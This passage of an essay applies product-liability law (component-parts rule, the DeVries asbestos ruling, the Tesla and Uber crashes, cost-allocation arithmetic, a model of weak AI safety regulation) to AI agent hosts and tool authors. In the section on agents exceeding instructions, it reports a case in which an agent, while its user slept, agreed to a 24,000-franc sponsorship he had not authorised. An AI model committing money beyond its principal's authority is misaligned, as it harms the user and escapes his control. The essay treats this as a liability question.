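In the Tennessee case, Komatsu supplied presses for a factory that made microwave ovens. Each press had a light curtain, an infrared beam that, if interrupted, stopped the line. The line's layout put a robot inside the area one curtain protected, so the factory had to switch that curtain off. Davis, a worker, reached between the curtain's posts to remove a piece of scrap metal, and the press crushed his hand.

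The federal trial court ruled for Komatsu. The appeals court asked Tennessee's supreme court whether the state recognised the component-parts rule, and the court said it did. The official comments to section 5 explain that without the rule, a component's seller would have to scrutinise products it had no role in developing.

Under the rule, the author of a general-purpose tool who has never dealt with the host's maker isn't liable if the tool works properly and the host uses it badly. But the rule also gives authors a reason to avoid working with host makers, because an author who helps redesign a host around a tool may share liability for the result, while one who publishes the tool and ignores questions may not. Technical advice alone doesn't count as substantial participation, so publishing a safety manual shouldn't make an author liable. US courts haven't settled how far software counts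 as a product.

### Warnings about somebody else's part

In *Air & Liquid Systems Corp. v. DeVries* (2019), the US Supreme Court considered the opposite situation, a product maker's duty to warn about a part that others add. Companies had supplied pumps, blowers and turbines to the US Navy, often without the asbestos that the equipment needed. The Navy added the asbestos later, and two sailors developed cancer.

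The majority held that a maker must warn about a part it didn't supply if its product requires the part, the maker knows or has reason to know that the combination is likely to be dangerous, and it has no reason to believe that users will realise this. The majority rejected liability for every combination a maker could foresee, since makers would then have to imagine countless uses and would give customers too many warnings. It also rejected the makers' claim that they never had to warn about parts they hadn't supplied.

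By analogy, a host's maker wouldn't have to warn about a particular server just because somebody might connect it. The maker of a host that is useless without tools might have to warn about a danger, such as prompt injection, that comes with nearly all useful combinations of host and tools. This is only an analogy, since the ruling is about warnings and the Court limited it to maritime law.

The judges disagreed about which party could prevent the harm more cheaply. The majority thought that the equipment's maker often knew more about the finished combination than the part's maker did. Justice Gorsuch, dissenting, argued that a product's maker is best placed to warn about it, and that sharing the duty with others weakens its incentive to do so. Both cited Guido Calabresi's *The Costs of Accidents*. For agent tools, either could be right, since the tool's author and the host's maker each know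 their own product better.

### Two road cases about the use of a part

On 7 May 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, hit a lorry crossing its path in Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. Mobileye, which had supplied the chip that processed the camera's images, said its emergency braking was designed to prevent rear-end collisions and that systems of that generation weren't designed to react to crossing vehicles. In September, after the companies ended their partnership, Mobileye said it had objected in 2015 to hands-free use of Autopilot and that Tesla's chief executive had agreed to require hands on the wheel. Tesla disputed this and attributed the criticism to its decision to develop its own vision system.

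In its 2017 report, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) named the lorry driver's failure to give way and the Tesla driver's inattention as the probable causes. It found that Tesla's design had contributed to the crash by letting the driver stop paying attention for long periods. Mobileye claimed that it had stated what a safety manual would call an assumption of use, an attentive driver with hands on the wheel, and that Tesla, the integrator, had ignored it. Mobileye could have proved this more easily if it had published the assumption rather than stating it in a private conversation between executives.

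The second case resembles the light curtain. On 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted into a self-driving test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Volvo had built the car with automatic emergency braking, but it was off whenever Uber's computer was driving. Uber told the NTSB that this was because the two companies' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes weren't designed to choose between commands from two systems.

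Uber's own system delayed emergency braking for a second to avoid reacting to false alarms. It relied on a human operator, who was looking at a phone. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements for the NTSB. Volvo's braking system would have avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. These were the supplier's own simulations, but they suggest that Uber had switched off a useful safeguard without replacing it.

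Similarly, an integrator may turn off a tool's prompt to avoid asking users twice. If the host's prompt then fails to appear, the component-parts rule would probably protect the tool's author, as it might have protected Volvo. Neither road case produced a court ruling on how supplier and integrator should share the cost. Uber settled with the woman's family, and US law doesn't allow NTSB reports as evidence in damages suits.

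### Agents that exceed their instructions

Older doctrines about employees and contractors may also help with agents. In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026), a Stanford researcher unconnected with the survey of hosts, distinguishes three situations: a person controls an AI system step by step, a person and an agent plan a task together, or an agent drifts towards a goal that nobody set.

In one of the paper's cases, a man asked an agent to arrange a speaking opportunity or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000, for a sponsorship. He eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend. Yao compares him to someone who hires an independent contractor, and argues that he shouldn't automatically be liable for what the agent agreed to because he chose the goal but not the means.

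A human contractor who exceeds instructions can be sued, but an agent can't, so Yao would place liability on the companies behind it. If the system lacked spending caps, limited authority or a confirmation step, "the developer, tool provider, or deployer may bear liability". Yao doesn't explain how these three should divide liability, which is the hard part for a tool author and an integrator who have never met. Under California's AB 316, a company that developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend itself merely by arguing that the system acted autonomously.

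Yao's most practical proposal is that courts use the record of prompts, tool calls and approvals to find the step where the agent stopped following its instructions. If the record is missing, they could draw conclusions against whoever controlled the logging, usually the host's operator. That would give the operator a good reason to keep a log, which would help the tool's author prove that the tool had worked. Logging wouldn't have helped the man in Davos claim under the EU Directive, though, because he lost only money.

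### The cheaper precaution depends on the number of hosts

Compensation also affects how careful the parties are. In this illustrative example, a tool causes an expected €10 of harm per host. Its author can make a repair that costs €800 once and prevents 60% of the harm. Each host can instead carry out a check that costs €4 and prevents 80%. With n hosts, the total cost of precautions and remaining harm is:

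no precaution: 10n

repair alone: 800 + 4n

checks alone: 4n + 2n = 6n

With 500 hosts, the total cost is €2,800 if the author makes the repair and €3,000 if the hosts run the checks, so the author should act. With 100 hosts, the repair brings the total to €1,200 and the checks bring it to €600, so the hosts should act. The two totals are equal at 400 hosts. A law that always puts the duty on the same party will therefore be wrong for some tools.

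Doing both isn't worthwhile here. If the two precautions work independently, adding the check after the repair prevents 80% of the remaining €4 of expected harm, or €3.20, but costs €4. If the expected harm were €20 per host, the check would prevent €6.40 and be worth adding.

Suppose each party takes a precaution only if doing so saves it money. The next table shows what happens under different rules about who ultimately pays for harm.

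| Who bears the harm | With 100 hosts | With 500 hosts |
|---|---|---|
| The hosts | Hosts check; total €600 | Hosts check; total €3,000 |
| The author | Nobody acts; total €1,000 | Author repairs; total €2,800 |
| Author 60%, hosts 40% | Nobody acts; total €1,000 | Author repairs; total €2,800 |
| Cheapest possible | Checks; €600 | Repair; €2,800 |

With 100 hosts, an author who pays for all the harm still won't make the repair, because it costs €800 and prevents only €600 of harm. The injured people get their money, but nobody becomes more careful. Splitting the liability doesn't help either, because a check prevents €8 of harm but saves a host that bears 40% only €3.20, less than the check costs. This illustrates Gorsuch's objection. With 500 hosts, however, the same shares lead to the cheapest result.

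The author could solve the problem by paying each of the 100 hosts €4 to carry out the check. This would cost €400 and reduce the harm the author has to pay for from €1,000 to €200. A car supplier could negotiate such a deal, but a tool's author may not know who the hosts are.

A court could help by basing recourse on fault instead of fixed shares. If a host had to bear the full €10 when it skipped a check it should have made, it would spend the €4 on the check. The court would need to know which precaution was reasonable, and judges are unlikely to have such exact figures. A published assumption of use would help because the court could ask whether the host had met it, but it wouldn't prove that the author had assigned the work to the party that could do it for less.

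### How a rule for one side changes the other's effort

Regulation can also make one party less careful. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models an upstream company that develops a general-purpose AI model and a downstream company that adapts it. In the simplest version, the upstream company raises safety from zero to a level b, and the downstream company then raises it to a final level s. Their costs are b² and (s − b)². Customers pay more for a safer product, and the companies share the revenue, which equals s.

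Without regulation and with an equal split, each company adds 0.25, so the final safety level is 0.5. The table compares this with two kinds of legal minimum. The middle row applies the paper's formulas to an equal split, and the last row is an example from the paper.

| Rule | Upstream adds | Downstream adds | Final safety | Upstream profit | Downstream profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
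| Downstream company must reach 0.38 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.0456 |
| Upstream must reach 0.5 and downstream 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Under the weak downstream rule, the product becomes less safe than it was without regulation. In an unregulated market, if the upstream company contributed nothing, the downstream company would add only 0.25 and the upstream company would earn half of that, 0.125, which is less than it earns by contributing. Once the law guarantees a safety level of 0.38, the upstream company can contribute nothing and still earn 0.19, slightly more than it earned by contributing without regulation.

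Laufer and colleagues prove that in every such game where both companies receive part of the revenue, some weak rule of this kind lowers final safety. A rule is weak if its legal minimum is at or below the safety level the companies would have reached anyway. The drop can be small. In the paper's example, where the companies also renegotiate their shares, final safety falls only from 0.50 to 0.49.

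The last row shows the benefit of regulating both companies. Each would prefer a safer product if the other also contributed, but the downstream company moves last and would gain by doing less than it promised. The law makes the promise credible, so safety doubles and both companies earn more.

In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, Laufer compares the downstream rule to making restaurants inspect their ingredients while leaving large suppliers alone. He also points out that the model doesn't measure any existing law or show whether to use liability, audits or other instruments.

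Applying the model to agent tools is an extrapolation. It fits a commercial author who shares revenue with a host and might drop a safeguard because every host must have a prompt, but not a hobbyist, who earns nothing from the tool and so has no financial reason to make it safe even without regulation. The model also assumes customers can recognise safety and will pay for it, but a family choosing a photo tool probably can't tell whether it fails closed.

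For commercial tools, the results are still a reason to be wary of placing a minimal duty on hosts alone. If hosts only had to show a prompt, tool authors could respond by removing better safeguards, such as delayed deletion.

### Authors who cannot pay

Liability gives an author no financial reason to spend more on preventing harm than the author could lose. In the cost example with 500 hosts, an €800 repair prevents €3,000 of harm, but an author with only €500 to lose would save money by not making it. If the harm then occurred, the author would be insolvent and somebody else would bear most of the loss.

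In the asbestos case, the companies that made the asbestos had gone bankrupt and the Navy was probably immune, so the families sued the equipment makers. Gorsuch suspected that the equipment makers' ability to pay had influenced the majority. He objected that liability should follow responsibility and not become a form of social insurance.

The EU Directive allows some of this insurance effect. If a host's maker bundles a tool whose author is bankrupt or exempt, the maker has to compensate the family and has little hope of recovering the money. That seems defensible when the maker chose the tool and profits from including it. The maker can read the open-source code, make the €800 repair itself or leave the tool out. It can't do any of this for a server that the user adds later, and in that case the family may also have nobody to claim from.

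Requiring every author to have insurance would close this gap, but it would drive away many hobbyists, as a certification fee would. A better compromise might be to require insurance only for dangerous functions. A host could let an uninsured tool read photographs or hide them for 30 days, but not permanently delete them until the author had insurance or the user had explicitly accepted the risk. Insurers might ask for a safety manual and test results before offering cover, which would reward careful authors. They might also refuse to insure small authors at all, because there is little claims history on which to base prices.

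Article 8(5) allows member states to compensate people who can't recover damages from anyone, preferably without public money. A fund financed by a small charge on commercial hosts would help families harmed by hobbyists' tools. But if every host paid the same charge however careful it was, the fund wouldn't encourage precautions. To do that, the charge would have to rise with each host's past claims.

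### What could settle the question

Early judgments will probably clarify when a directory listing amounts to consent. Article 19 requires member states to publish final appeal judgments, and the European Commission will collect them in a public database. By December 2030 the Commission must also evaluate the Directive, including the availability of product liability insurance. Neither the database nor the evaluation will show how companies divide most losses, because companies tend to settle recourse claims privately, though insurers could publish anonymous figures on what authors and integrators finally paid.

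Researchers could use the exemption for non-commercial open-source software to measure whether liability makes authors careful. They would draw a random sample of tools that delete household data, some from commercial authors and some from exempt ones. They would count how many ask for confirmation, delay deletion or refuse to delete when nobody can answer, then repeat the count two years after the Directive takes effect. Commercial authors might improve faster for other reasons, such as customer pressure, so the researchers should also track commercial tools that delete business data, because the owners of that data can't claim under the Directive.

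They should record the hosts' defaults at the same time. If authors added safeguards while hosts removed prompts, overall safety could stay the same or fall, as in the model. If commercial household tools improved no faster than the others, liability would be compensating people without making authors more careful, which would strengthen the case for requiring particular safeguards directly.
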